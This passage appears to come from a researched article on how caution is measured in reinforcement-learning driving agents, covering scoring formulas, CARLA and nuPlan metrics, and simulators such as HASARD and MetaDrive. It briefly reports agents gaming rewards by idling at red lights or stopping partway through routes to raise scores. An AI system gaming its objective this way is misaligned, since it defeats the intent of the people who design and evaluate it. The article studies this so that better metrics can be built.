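Both methods need a safe alternative that the agent knows well. The detour looks safe only because the agent has 1,000 crash-free observations of each of its cells. The highest plausible crash probability is therefore 0.19% per cell, or 4.6% over the 25 cells before the goal. With 100 observations per cell, the total would be about 38%, and the detour would lose its advantage. The agents trained on 1% of the digits had the same problem with the help action. If everything is unfamiliar, planning for the worst case gives an agent little reason to prefer one option over another.

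### Caution while the agent is still learning

Neither driver learns anything once it sets off. An agent that keeps learning can start cautious and relax as it finds out more. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) proposes an agent that plans for a wide range of possibilities while it is unsure what environment it is in, then narrows that range as it learns. In the paper's example, the agent crawls across a bridge until it is about 98% sure that conditions are benign, then sprints. However, an agent that maximized its average reward would switch at the same point, because the added caution lowers the value of both options equally.

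An agent can also defer to someone else when its own plan looks poor. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe an agent that normally receives rewards between 0 and 1 but allows for a very large loss. When its predicted value falls below a threshold, it hands control to a trusted mentor, such as a human operator. They prove, for an idealized agent, that certain simple kinds of event can happen for the first time only while a mentor is in control. The guarantee depends on the mentors being safe, because the agent may later repeat whatever they have done.

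## How is caution measured without rewarding an agent that stands still?

An agent that never moves never drives into lava or hits another car, so it would look safest if researchers counted only crashes. They can't rely on arrivals alone either, because that would leave out how many crashes happened along the way. There are several ways to combine the two counts, and the choice can decide which agent scores best.

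Three imaginary agents each drive 1,000 episodes, with a parked car for comparison. Each episode ends in a success, a crash or a stall, meaning time runs out with neither a success nor a crash.

| Agent | Successes | Stalls | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| C | 900 | 90 | 10 |
| Parked car | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

### Two rates side by side

The simplest approach is to report the fraction of episodes that end in success and the fraction that end in a crash. Kenton and colleagues did this for their lava grids, where the remaining episodes timed out.

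The two rates don't weigh a stall against a crash, so they often don't show which agent is best. A has the most successes, B has no crashes, and C falls between them on both counts. Only the parked car is clearly worse than another agent, because B also has no crashes and sometimes arrives. The rates also ignore differences within each category, so a slow bump and a fatal collision each count as one crash.

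### One reward with a crash penalty

To get a single ranking, a researcher can give 1 point for a success, nothing for a stall and −P for a crash:

average reward = (successes − P × crashes) / episodes.

| Crash penalty P | A | B | C | Parked car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.90** | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.60 | **0.80** | 0 |
| 50 | −1.55 | **0.60** | 0.40 | 0 |

Each agent scores highest at one of these penalties. C has 40 fewer crashes than A but 50 fewer successes, a loss of 1.25 successes per crash avoided. B has 10 fewer crashes than C but 300 fewer successes, a loss of 30 per crash avoided. A therefore scores highest when the penalty P is below 1.25, C when it is between 1.25 and 30, and B when it is above 30. At exactly 30, B and C tie at 0.60.

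This formula counts a stall only as a missed success. If it also subtracts S points for each stall, B and C tie at P = 30 + 31S. With S = 1, the tie moves from P = 30 to P = 61, because B stalls far more often than C.

### Rewards that teach an agent to wait

When the reward is also used for training, a poorly chosen one can produce an agent that doesn't drive at all. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) studied this in *CaRL*, using the driving simulator CARLA and the reward from Roach, an earlier reinforcement learning driver. That reward adds separate terms for speed, position and orientation.

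At a red light the ideal speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward at every step. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some agents learned to wait through the green light and collect the reward for the next red one. Many eventually stopped waiting but still approached green lights slowly. In another experiment, agents got stuck standing still on many routes, since a stationary car keeps a good position and orientation.

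Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a product. At each step t the agent receives

rₜ = RCₜ × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T,

where RCₜ is the percentage of the route it completed in that step. Each factor p is 1 unless the agent breaks a lesser rule, such as the speed limit, in which case it is smaller. A collision ends the episode and subtracts T = 1.

A stationary car now earns nothing, and the whole route is worth at most 100 points, so the car can't collect endless reward by waiting. A car that crashes after 30% of the route gets 29 points if it broke no other rules, because the crash penalty, T, is 1 point. The penalty has to be small because an untrained driver crashes on almost every attempt. If T were 50, the same drive would score −20, and the agent would do better to stay parked.

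### A limit instead of a price

A designer who can't say how many successes a crash is worth may still be able to say how many crashes are too many. The constrained Markov decision process adds a cost signal to the ordinary reward, for example 1 for each crash. The aim is to find the policy π that

maximizes J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the limit.

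If crashes are limited to 2% of episodes, A's 5% crash rate rules it out. B and C qualify, and C wins because it succeeds more often. B would win under a limit of 0.5%. The parked car satisfies every limit but has the lowest reward.

If the designer can also mix policies, an agent that drives like A in a random quarter of episodes and like C in the rest does better than C alone. It succeeds in about 91% of all episodes, compared with 90% for C, and crashes in exactly 2%, the most the limit allows. It uses the full allowance because crashes below the limit carry no penalty.

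Many learning algorithms handle the limit by maximizing J_R − λJ_C, where λ is a crash penalty that the algorithm raises while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers while the agent is below it. At the 2% limit, λ settles at 1.25, the penalty at which A and C tie. For any limit between 0 and 1%, the best mixture combines B and C, and the implied penalty rises to 30. Tightening the limit slightly can therefore make the implied penalty 24 times as high.

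A limit on average cost also doesn't restrict how costs are spread across episodes. Twenty episodes with one violation each have the same total cost as 19 episodes with none and one with 20.

### Looking only at the worst episodes

CVaR gives more weight to crashes without changing the penalty. For N episodes sorted from worst to best, CVaR at the fraction α is the average return of the first αN. With P = 10, the results are:

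| Worst episodes included | A | B | C | Parked car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −10 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

On CVaR at 5%, the parked car ties with B and beats C. B's worst 50 episodes are all stalls, so its 600 successes don't affect its score. Penalizing stalls wouldn't separate B from the parked car, because both would lose the same amount in each of those episodes. C overtakes B only at fractions above 20%, where CVaR includes many ordinary episodes. CVaR at a small fraction therefore needs to be reported with the success rate or the mean return.

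### How hard the agent hits

None of these measures reflects how violent a crash is unless the designer builds that into the penalty. *Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA* criticizes existing driving metrics because they generally can't compare the severity of failures.

One remedy is to record speed at impact, because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. If A's 50 crashes all happened at 5 mph and C's 10 all happened at 40 mph, C's crashes would involve about 13 times as much energy in total, and A might be the safer driver.

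Average impact speed can rise even when a driver becomes safer. A driver that has ten crashes at 10 mph and ten at 40 mph averages 25 mph. If it learns to avoid the slow crashes, its average rises to 40 mph. Dividing the total impact energy by the number of episodes, including those without a crash, avoids this problem, but a car that stays parked would still get a perfect result.

An early CARLA benchmark used a cruder measure, counting only collisions with an impact above a threshold, according to CARLA's *Driving Benchmark Performance Metrics*. This excludes light scrapes but treats all harder collisions alike.

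### CARLA's driving score

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition in which software drives set routes through simulated towns. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the driving score for one route as

driving score = R × P, with P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ).

R is the percentage of the route completed, nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and cⱼ is the coefficient for that type. The final score is the average over all routes.

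The previous version, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, multiplied the score by a fixed factor for every infraction.

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 |
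| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Taking over four minutes in a blocking scenario | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Driving too slowly, per quarter of the route | as low as 0.70 | up to 0.40 |

The car earns no credit for any part of the route it drives off-road. The simulation ends a route if the car strays more than 30 meters from it or takes no action for 180 simulated seconds.

CARLA introduced version 2.1 in March 2025 because competitors had found that they could score higher by stopping partway through a route. Suppose a car hits another vehicle after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the route. The table shows the car's score if it stops just before one of these collisions and if it finishes the route.

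| Route completed | Collisions | Score in 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 40% | 1 | **24.0** | 23.5 |
| 60% | 2 | 21.6 | 25.0 |
| 80% | 3 | 17.3 | 25.8 |
| 100% | 4 | 13.0 | **26.3** |

The car does best under the old formula by giving up 40% of the way through the route, but it should finish under the new one. CARLA advises against comparing results from the two versions.

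The change removes the reward for stopping when infractions are spread evenly along the route, but stopping can still raise the expected score in other cases. A car that has driven 90% of a route without an infraction has 90 points. If it completes the route but hits one vehicle on the way, it scores 59, so stopping gives a higher expected score when the chance of that collision is above about 24%. The old formula gave nearly the same threshold, 25%.

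The coefficients also produce some odd scores. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route scores 50, the same as one that finishes after running four stop signs or one that stops safely halfway. A car that finishes without a collision but gets the full slow-driving penalty in every quarter of the route scores only 38.

If every stall happens halfway along the route and every crash involves one vehicle, after which the car finishes the route, the score is 97.9 for A, 95.1 for C and 80 for B. A ranks first despite crashing five times as often as C because an agent loses more points for stalling halfway than for a collision.

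### nuPlan's closed-loop score

nuPlan is a planning benchmark built from about 1,300 hours of human driving in four cities. Its closed-loop tests, in which the car's own actions determine what it meets next, last up to 15 seconds each. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, write the score for a scenario as

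score = (product of the multipliers) × (weighted average of the other measures).

The documentation of nuPlan (2023) sets the multipliers as follows:

- Collisions: 0 for an at-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, or for several with objects such as traffic cones. A single collision with an object gives ½.
- Drivable area: 0 if a corner of the car goes more than 0.3 meters outside it.
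- Direction: 0 for driving more than 6 meters against the traffic within a second, and ½ for more than 2 meters.
- Progress: 0 if the car covers no more than 20% of the distance the human driver covered.

The weighted average has four parts. Time to collision has a weight of 5 and scores 1 or 0, depending on whether the car always stays more than 0.95 seconds from a collision at current speeds and headings. Progress relative to the human driver also has a weight of 5, keeping to the speed limit has 4, and comfort has 2. (A table in the documentation also gives driving direction a weight of 5, but the accompanying text uses it as a multiplier, as Dauner and colleagues do.)

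The progress rule stops a parked car from scoring well, but it creates a sharp threshold. A car that covers 19% of the human's distance scores 0, while one that covers 25% and gets full marks for everything else scores (5 + 5 × 0.25 + 4 + 2)/16, or 77 out of 100. If the human driver stood still throughout the scenario, a stationary car gets full marks for progress.

For the three agents, a stall near the start and a collision with a vehicle both score 0. If all successes score equally, the agents rank by success rate, and A again ranks first. The severity of a collision doesn't affect the score, because nuPlan records collision energy but scores only the number of collisions.

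Comparing an agent's progress with a human driver's can also penalize lawful driving. Dauner and colleagues point out that the recorded drivers often exceeded the speed limit, which makes a perfect score practically impossible.

Neither nuPlan's nor CARLA's driving score directly measures caution about a hazard that the car can't yet see. In nuPlan, a car driving at the 60 mph speed limit on an unlit road gets full marks if nothing appears in its lane. In CARLA, a car that slows to 36 mph could even lose points if the traffic around it keeps going at 60.

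### When stopping causes the crash

In the examples so far, an agent that stalls does no harm beyond failing its task. But a car that stops in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing can cause a serious accident.

Suppose something hits the stalled car in one stall out of ten. A still has 50 crashes, but B now has 40, C has 19 and the parked car has 100. C now has more successes and fewer crashes than B, and only C meets the 2% limit. C is safer than B whenever more than about 3% of stalls end this way.

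The benchmarks differ on whether the tested car is at fault when another vehicle hits it from behind. Under nuPlan's rules, the tested car isn't at fault in that case or in any collision that happens while it is stopped. Dauner and colleagues explain that most of the surrounding traffic doesn't react. A replayed car follows its recorded path even if the tested car is standing in it, so blaming the tested car would be unfair. But the exemption also covers a car that stops for no good reason. CARLA does count rear-end collisions against the tested car, according to Jaeger and colleagues, who found them to be one of their driver's two main kinds of failure.

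More realistic traffic would make it easier to assign blame. nuPlan's standard reactive cars follow the vehicle ahead but can't detect cars in neighboring lanes. In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) proposed a new version of the score that keeps nuPlan's measures but replaces these cars with ones trained on recorded traffic. Nearly all the planners they tested scored lower on this version. The standard cars were also so passive that planners could force their way into a lane without being penalized.

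### What a convincing comparison includes

Test layouts should be new to the agent. Kenton and colleagues kept their training and test grids separate, and CARLA's qualifying rounds use an unseen map. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that both of their benchmarks allow training in the towns used for testing, so their results don't show how the driver would perform in a new town.

The results also need error margins. C's 10 crashes in 1,000 episodes give a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%, so C probably meets the 2% limit. One crash in 100 episodes would give the same 1% rate, but the interval would reach 5.4%.

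An agent's score also depends on luck in training, which running more test episodes doesn't measure. Jaeger and colleagues trained most of their agents five times from different random seeds and tested each one three times. With Roach's original settings, the driving score averaged 22 with a standard deviation of 14 across seeds. If the five results are roughly normally distributed, the 95% interval for the mean runs from about 5 to 39, too wide to rank Roach against most rivals. Kenton and colleagues used nine seeds for the grids, but in CoinRun each ensemble used all five trained agents, leaving one result per ensemble and no interval. Hagedorn and colleagues tested the networks released by each planner's developers. This avoids disputes over faulty retraining, but it doesn't show how much a planner's score would vary between training runs.

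A parked car is a useful baseline because it takes almost no effort to test. In the three-agent example, the parked car scores higher than A once the crash penalty exceeds 19, and higher than C once the penalty exceeds 90. An agent that scores below the parked car would do better under that measure by not driving. If the parked car scores close to the best agents, the measure is of little use for judging driving.

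Researchers can also report the penalties at which the ranking changes, here 1.25 and 30, so that readers can decide for themselves how bad a crash is. This requires the underlying counts as well as the final score. CARLA publishes infractions per kilometer, which lets others try different weights.

The last check is whether the agent stops being cautious in familiar situations. In Mohammedalamen and colleagues' work, the most cautious digit reader passed because it rarely asked for help with familiar digits. Suppose that B also stalls in 40% of safe, familiar episodes, while C's stall rate falls from 9% to 1%. B's stalling then does not depend on novelty, even though B never crashed in the test.

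## What do three-dimensional and traffic simulators add?

An agent in a grid world receives a code for each cell and moves one cell at a time. A simulator can instead give the agent camera images or laser readings, let it steer and brake by degrees, and surround it with vehicles that respond to its actions. These features make a test more like driving, but they don't make it a test of foresight. Whether it tests foresight depends on how long before the harm the agent has to act and how often it meets the hazard in training, and each simulator's rules determine both.

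### Robots among marked hazards

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) introduced a set of environments in which simulated robots have to complete tasks without breaking safety rules. A robot might have to reach a series of goals or push a box to them. It breaks a rule when it enters a marked area, touches a pillar or disturbs a fragile vase. Some of the objects around it move. Each of the 18 environments draws a new layout at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a route (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the suite with more robots, camera input and tasks for several agents.

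Under these rules, harm begins on contact, so the robot only has to act early enough to stop or turn. The hazards are also common. Ray and colleagues included algorithms that ignore costs to show that a robot that does its task well isn't necessarily safe.

Safety Gym was built for a different problem, keeping an agent safe while it learns. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average cost over the whole of training as well as the final policy's cost. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without experiencing them. The algorithms in the benchmark fall short of that because they learn what to avoid by incurring costs. Among them, the methods that gradually adjust a penalty surprised the researchers by doing better than Constrained Policy Optimization, which recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update.

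Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) object in *HASARD* that the tasks in Safety-Gymnasium all amount to reaching a target while avoiding collisions, and that the moving objects follow fixed paths. The fixed paths are not clearly a weakness, because an agent can plan around an object whose path it can predict but can often only react to one that moves at random.

### A safety test built on Doom

HASARD runs on the engine of the video game Doom. The agent sees a small first-person image with a 90-degree field of view and has to remember whatever is behind it. An episode lasts 60 seconds, or 2,100 frames, and the agent chooses an action every four frames, nearly nine times a second.

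The table lists the six tasks. The last column gives the average cost per episode on the easiest level for PPO, which ignored costs.

| Task | What causes a cost | Time from choice to harm | PPO's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy Rush: collect health items | Picking up a harmful item | Almost none | 52 items |
| Volcanic Venture: collect items among lava | Standing on lava | One step, or the length of a jump | 173 health points |
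| Collateral Damage: fire rockets at enemies | Killing neutral creatures | The rocket's flight | 41 creatures |
| Detonator's Dilemma: shoot explosive barrels | Killing neutral creatures or hurting itself | The explosion, or a chain of them | 14 points |
| Precipice Plunge: descend a cave | Damage from long falls | The length of the fall | 476 health points |
| Armament Burden: carry weapons to a base | Carrying too much | Almost none, then for as long as the load stays too heavy | 109 points |

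None of these hazards is rare. In Remedy Rush, PPO picked up a harmful item nearly every second. The standard cost limit for that task allows five harmful items per episode. Training lasts 500 million steps, or at least 238,000 episodes, so an agent that stayed exactly at the limit would pick up more than a million of them during training.

The delays are mostly short too, but the harder levels add some decisions with later consequences. In Armament Burden, level 3 adds 20 acid pits that take all the agent's health. The agent can jump over a pit, but perhaps not with a heavy load, so the weapon it picks up at the far end of the map may determine whether it can cross. In Remedy Rush, the lights go out at regular intervals on levels 2 and 3. An agent that has already found night-vision goggles can still tell the health items from the harmful ones.

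### What the agents learned, and what a person did better

Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO with five variants that take costs into account, training each one five times. PPOCost subtracts costs from the reward. PPOLag adjusts the penalty over time to keep the agent's costs within a limit. PPOPID does the same but also responds directly to the size of the current excess and how fast the cost is changing. PPOSauté adds safety information to the agent's state, and P3O uses another form of penalty.

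PPOPID was the most reliable. It stayed at or very near the limit in every task and usually earned more reward than the other variants that did so. PPOLag also kept close to the limits but often earned the least, while PPOSauté and P3O exceeded them in several tasks. A person also played ten episodes of each environment. This table shows reward and cost on level 3.

| Task | Cost limit | PPO | PPOPID | Human |
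|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 50 | 2.0 / 118 | 2.8 / 34 | 9.0 / 31 |
| Volcanic Venture | 50 | 42.2 / 348 | 25.8 / 49 | 35.3 / 50 |
| Remedy Rush | 5 | 53.2 / 68 | 13.5 / 5.1 | 36.9 / 4.2 |
| Collateral Damage | 5 | 34.9 / 84 | 14.5 / 5.0 | 16.4 / 5.0 |
| Precipice Plunge | 50 | 487 / 894 | 54 / 50 | 105 / 22 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 5 | 49.4 / 24 | 20.5 / 4.9 | 37.1 / 4.1 |

PPOPID came close to the human only in Collateral Damage, where it earned more than the human on the two easier levels. That task rewards quick, accurate aim, and the agent has almost no reaction time.

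Tomilin and colleagues report that the human often won on the harder levels with strategies that none of the algorithms learned. The person could throw away heavy weapons far from the base, hoping lighter ones would appear nearer to it, or push barrels away from bystanders before shooting them. The agents left heavy weapons alone and tended to avoid barrels. They also never learned to look for the goggles early in an episode. The researchers note that none of these actions brings an immediate reward.

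Discounting may have contributed. The agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, so a reward 20 seconds away counted for about 17% of its value. The goggles help for the rest of the episode, but much of that benefit came too late to count for much in training. The agents may also not have finished learning. When PPOPID practised Remedy Rush on all three levels in turn, it earned 18.8 on the hardest one, compared with 6.7 after the same amount of training on that level alone.

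### A leap into the cave

On level 1 of Precipice Plunge, PPO jumped straight to the bottom almost every time, ignoring a staircase that it could have descended unharmed. This can be inferred from its scores. The agent earns 0.05 points per unit of depth, so PPO's reward of 243 means that it descended about 4,870 units. An agent that falls loses 0.1 health points for each unit beyond the first 96, so it would lose 477 in a single fall of 4,870 units. PPO's average cost, measured in health points lost, was 476. The researchers' maps of its movements are consistent with this.

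PPOCost multiplies the cost by a chosen factor before subtracting it from the reward. With a factor of 0.5, each further unit of falling loses 0.05 points, which cancels the reward for depth, and the average cost stayed high at 399. With a factor of 1, a long fall loses points overall, and the average cost dropped to about 2. The staircase was much the better choice in both cases because it earns the full reward without any penalty, but the agent apparently didn't learn to use it until jumping lost points overall.

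Tomilin and colleagues also tested a stricter version in which any violation ends the episode or wipes out the agent's progress. In five of the six tasks, PPOLag learned to do nothing and so earned almost no reward. In Precipice Plunge, however, it learned to climb down. Its average cost there was 0.65, compared with exactly 10 for PPO, whose first leap ended the episode. If each fatal fall adds a cost of 10, PPOLag still fell in about one episode in 15.

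### Building roads from blocks

MetaDrive, a driving simulator, generates its own maps. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *MetaDrive*, describe seven kinds of road block: straights, curves, ramps, forks, roundabouts, T-intersections and four-way intersections. Each has adjustable features, such as the number of lanes or the sharpness of a bend, and open ends where other blocks can attach. The generator builds a map as follows:

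1. Choose a kind of block at random and draw its features at random.
2. Rotate the block so that one of its open ends meets an open end of the existing road.
3. Keep the block if it doesn't cross any road already on the map. Otherwise, try another.
4. If a set number of attempts all fail, remove the previous block and continue from there.
5. Stop when the map has the required number of blocks.

The researchers divided the generated scenes into a training set and a test set. They trained agents with PPO and with SAC, which learns repeatedly from stored experience, and varied the number of training scenes. Agents trained on a single scene did much worse on the test scenes than on the one they had trained on. As the number of training scenes grew, success on the test scenes rose, crashes and departures from the road fell sharply, and the gap between training and test performance closed.

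These test maps are new, but they use the same kinds of block. Li and colleagues also tested the PPO agents on scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo, where training on more generated maps did not improve results. Success did improve when they replaced some of the generated training scenes with recorded ones, keeping the total at 100.

### Scattered obstacles

MetaDrive's safe-driving task places broken-down vehicles, cones and barriers at random on the road. Each time step of a collision adds 1 to the cost, but the drive continues. Li and colleagues gave the constrained methods a cost limit of 1 per episode and tested all the agents on unseen maps.

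| Method | Average cost | Reached the destination |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, costs subtracted from reward | 3.38 | 80% |
| SAC, adjustable penalty | 1.90 | 71% |
| PPO, costs subtracted from reward | 3.33 | 21% |
| PPO, adjustable penalty | 1.82 | 48% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 1.71 | 21% |
| Imitation of human drives | 1.00 | 1% |
| Offline learning from human drives | 6.82 | 11% |

With SAC, the adjustable penalty cut the cost by 44% but also lowered the success rate by nine percentage points. None of the constrained methods met the limit on the test maps. The imitator had the lowest cost but almost never arrived, so its low cost doesn't show that it drove carefully. In a separate comparison, PPO agents trained on only a few maps had low costs on those maps but high costs on new ones. Training on more maps reduced the cost on new maps.

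An average of two or three points per drive means collisions are routine, as in HASARD. The agent also has enough distance to react. Its simulated laser scanner reaches 50 meters, and its top speed is 80 km/h. If its brakes match those assumed in the headlight flyer, it would need about 48 meters to stop from that speed, not counting any delay before it brakes. Unlike the driver on low beams, it could therefore drive at top speed and still just stop for a stationary obstacle when the scanner detects it.

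Some hazards are hidden, however, because each laser beam measures only the distance to the nearest object. A vehicle in front can block the view of a broken-down car, and an agent that follows too closely may detect the car too late. The costs don't distinguish these collisions from those with obstacles in plain view.

### More roads, worse drivers

*Driver Dojo* (Rietsch, Huang and colleagues, 2022) offers finer control over what varies. It generates roundabouts, intersections and three kinds of highway scene, changing details such as the number of lanes and the angles at which roads meet. It draws 200 types of driver from distributions over 34 characteristics, including impatience and the chance of overlooking another car at a junction. The agent's car can follow one of five models of vehicle motion, with the measurements of a Ford Escort, a BMW or a VW van.

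A researcher can limit the number of maps and the number of traffic situations separately, but changing either limit also changes which maps the simulator generates. For example, adding traffic situations to a set of 100 maps produces a different set of 100 maps.

The researchers trained three algorithms on either 100 or 10,000 scenes and tested them on different scenes. DQN and PPO also appeared in the grid experiments. The third, FQF, is related to DQN but estimates the whole range of possible returns. The table shows the results for intersections.

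| Algorithm | Crashed, 100 scenes | Finished, 100 scenes | Crashed, 10,000 scenes | Finished, 10,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21% | 59% | 54% | 35% |
| PPO | 24% | 56% | 35% | 44% |
| FQF | 16% | 56% | 18% | 51% |

More variety made all three worse here, the opposite of what happened in MetaDrive. The pattern was similar for DQN and PPO on highway entries. At roundabouts, the differences were small, and FQF finished more often after training on 10,000 scenes. Rietsch and colleagues suspect that their networks were too small for so many different scenes.

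The amount of training may matter as much. Under the listed settings, each agent trains for a million steps of 0.2 seconds. That is 20 seconds of driving per scene with 10,000 scenes, but more than half an hour per scene with 100. The agents with the larger set may have needed longer to learn to drive. With only two training runs per algorithm, some of the difference could also be luck. The result doesn't overturn MetaDrive's, but it shows that adding maps does not guarantee better driving on new ones.

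Driver Dojo has one hazard that requires foresight. Cars ahead of the agent sometimes brake hard without warning. Suppose the agent and the car in front are both traveling at 130 km/h, the simulator's top speed, and the front car needs 70 meters to stop while the agent's needs 90. The agent may also start braking one step late, which adds 7 meters. Unless it can change lanes, it must already be at least 27 meters behind when the front car brakes. An agent that waits for a sign of danger before increasing the gap will hit the other car.

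The reported crash rates don't show how many crashes began this way. The rewards also give the agent little reason to hang back. It earns 1 point per step at full speed, so the 10-point crash penalty equals what it earns in two seconds at that speed, though the agent also loses any later rewards because the crash ends its run.

### Seeing, steering or planning

Researchers can calculate the best policy and every point of no return on a small grid, but this isn't feasible when the state includes the positions and speeds of many vehicles and the agent sees only an image. Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the optimal strategy in HASARD, so they compared agents with a human player. That player probably didn't play optimally either. Without an optimal policy for comparison, it is hard to tell whether an agent hit a hazard because of a mistake in seeing, steering or planning.

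Researchers can narrow down the cause by making one part of the task easier or harder while leaving the rest alone. HASARD includes experiments of this kind:

- **Seeing.** When each type of object had its own fixed color, PPOPID's reward in Armament Burden rose by 21% at a similar cost. When PPO also received the distance to everything in view, its reward in Precipice Plunge rose by 34%. PPO ignores costs, so that second gain doesn't show that it descended more safely.
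- **Steering.** With Doom's full set of controls instead of a simplified set, PPOLag's reward in Precipice Plunge fell from 147 to 41, although it kept to the cost limit.

These experiments show that poor vision and clumsy control account for part of some scores, but they used different algorithms and tasks, so they can't show how much of any one agent's failure came from each source. Results from the driving simulators suggest the same. Li and colleagues found that their agents learned faster from laser readings and road data than from images. In Driver Dojo, PPO did best when it chose from a few fixed steering and pedal positions, and did much worse with continuous controls or a view from above.

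Reactive traffic is harder to assess. MetaDrive can replace recorded cars, which ignore the agent, with rule-based drivers that respond to it. *TorchDriveEnv* (Lavington, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses drivers learned from data and keeps separate test scenes, including one where a parked car blocks the road and one where an overtaking car approaches head-on in the agent's lane. But cars that give way can hide the agent's mistakes, as nuPlan's passive cars did, and the agent can't learn from a crash that another driver prevented.

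Grids and simulators therefore support different conclusions. A failure on a grid can show that an agent chose badly even though a safe route existed and it had the information it needed, but a success doesn't show whether the agent would recognize the same hazard in a camera image. In a simulator, a success shows that perception, planning and control worked together under those conditions, while a failure is hard to attribute to any one of them. Building the same decision on a grid, with the same delay and hazard rate, would help explain why an agent fails in a simulator. An agent that passes on the grid but fails in the simulator probably has trouble with perception or control.

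### Reflex or foresight?

Most hazards in these simulators are common and visible, and an agent can avoid them a moment before contact. A fast, accurate agent that never looks more than a second or two ahead could do well in much of Safety Gym, Remedy Rush and MetaDrive's obstacle task. Collateral Damage requires some prediction, but the agent gets dozens of chances per minute to learn how far to aim ahead of a moving target.

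The designers would probably reply that they need frequent hazards. A benchmark that counts violations during training, as Safety Gym does, needs violations to occur, and a hazard that appeared once in 10,000 episodes would barely affect any score. An agent that can't avoid lava it sees often is also unlikely to plan for lava it has never seen. Tomilin and colleagues describe their tasks as requiring prediction of the short-term future, and present HASARD as a foundation for research rather than a model of real applications.

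This is a good defense of the simulators as tests of safe learning, but it doesn't show that their scores measure how well agents avoid rare hazards. The human player's advantage suggests that reacting quickly and planning far ahead are separate skills. To tell which skill a task requires, researchers could retrain an agent to discount future costs steeply, say by half at each decision, while leaving its rewards unchanged. If its violations didn't increase, avoiding the hazard would require little foresight.

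The simulators could support harder tests with little modification. HASARD processed about 54,000 frames per second in training, 300 times as many as Safety-Gymnasium on the same computer. At that speed, the 30,000 episodes needed to show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 would take about 20 minutes instead of four days. In MetaDrive, a researcher could train an agent on clear roads and scatter obstacles only in the test. Shortening the scanner's range to 25 meters would also recreate the problem of the unlit road. With the same brakes, the agent could stop within that distance only from about 58 km/h or less, so it would have to slow down even when the scanner detected nothing ahead.

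Rietsch and colleagues note a similar gap in their own simulator, Driver Dojo. It has no pedestrians, and it has no objects that block the view at intersections and would make a human driver creep forward in case something was coming.

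## How do learned drivers cope with scenes outside their training?

MetaDrive and Driver Dojo test drivers on new road layouts built from the same parts as the training roads. In 2020, two groups of researchers made larger changes. One tested drivers on kinds of road absent from their training, and the other gave a driver a wider car than any it had trained with.

### The first roundabout

CARLA's public challenge let drivers train on the same scenarios used in the test. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) describe two methods that almost always succeeded when trained in one CARLA town and tested in another. The same methods succeeded in 8% and 20% of runs on roundabouts, which were not in their training.

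The researchers built a benchmark called CARNOVEL from scenes like these. Every driver learns from recordings of CARLA's rule-based autopilot in a single town, then has to handle roundabouts, hills, turns at unusual angles and a busy town. Because this is imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, the driver gets no rewards and can learn about danger only from what the autopilot avoids.

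Filos and colleagues' own driver uses an ensemble. Each network rates how likely the autopilot would be to follow a given path. In a strange scene, some networks may give a high rating to a path that ends in a crash. This invented example has three networks and two paths:

| Path | Network A | Network B | Network C | Plain average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the central island | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
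| Around the island | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

One version of the driver chooses the path whose lowest rating is highest. Another averages the logarithms of the ratings, which ranks the paths by geometric mean. Both go around the island, while a driver that used the plain average would go across it. In Mohammedalamen and colleagues' driving grid, plain averaging hid the low ratings from a few networks. Averaging logarithms doesn't, because a single rating near zero greatly lowers a path's score.

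The table shows how often each driver reached its destination without an infraction.

| Driver | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% | 70% | 20% | 47% |
| Ensemble, highest rating | 69% | 75% | 6% | 51% |
| Ensemble, average of logarithms | 84% | 98% | 38% | 65% |
| Ensemble, lowest rating | 87% | 88% | 42% | 63% |

The gains are most convincing on hills and roundabouts, though even the best driver failed at most roundabouts. On unusual turns, the margins of error are as large as the differences. An ensemble that judged each plan by the highest rating from any of its networks did worse on roundabouts than a single network, so having several networks helps only if the driver gives weight to the low ratings.

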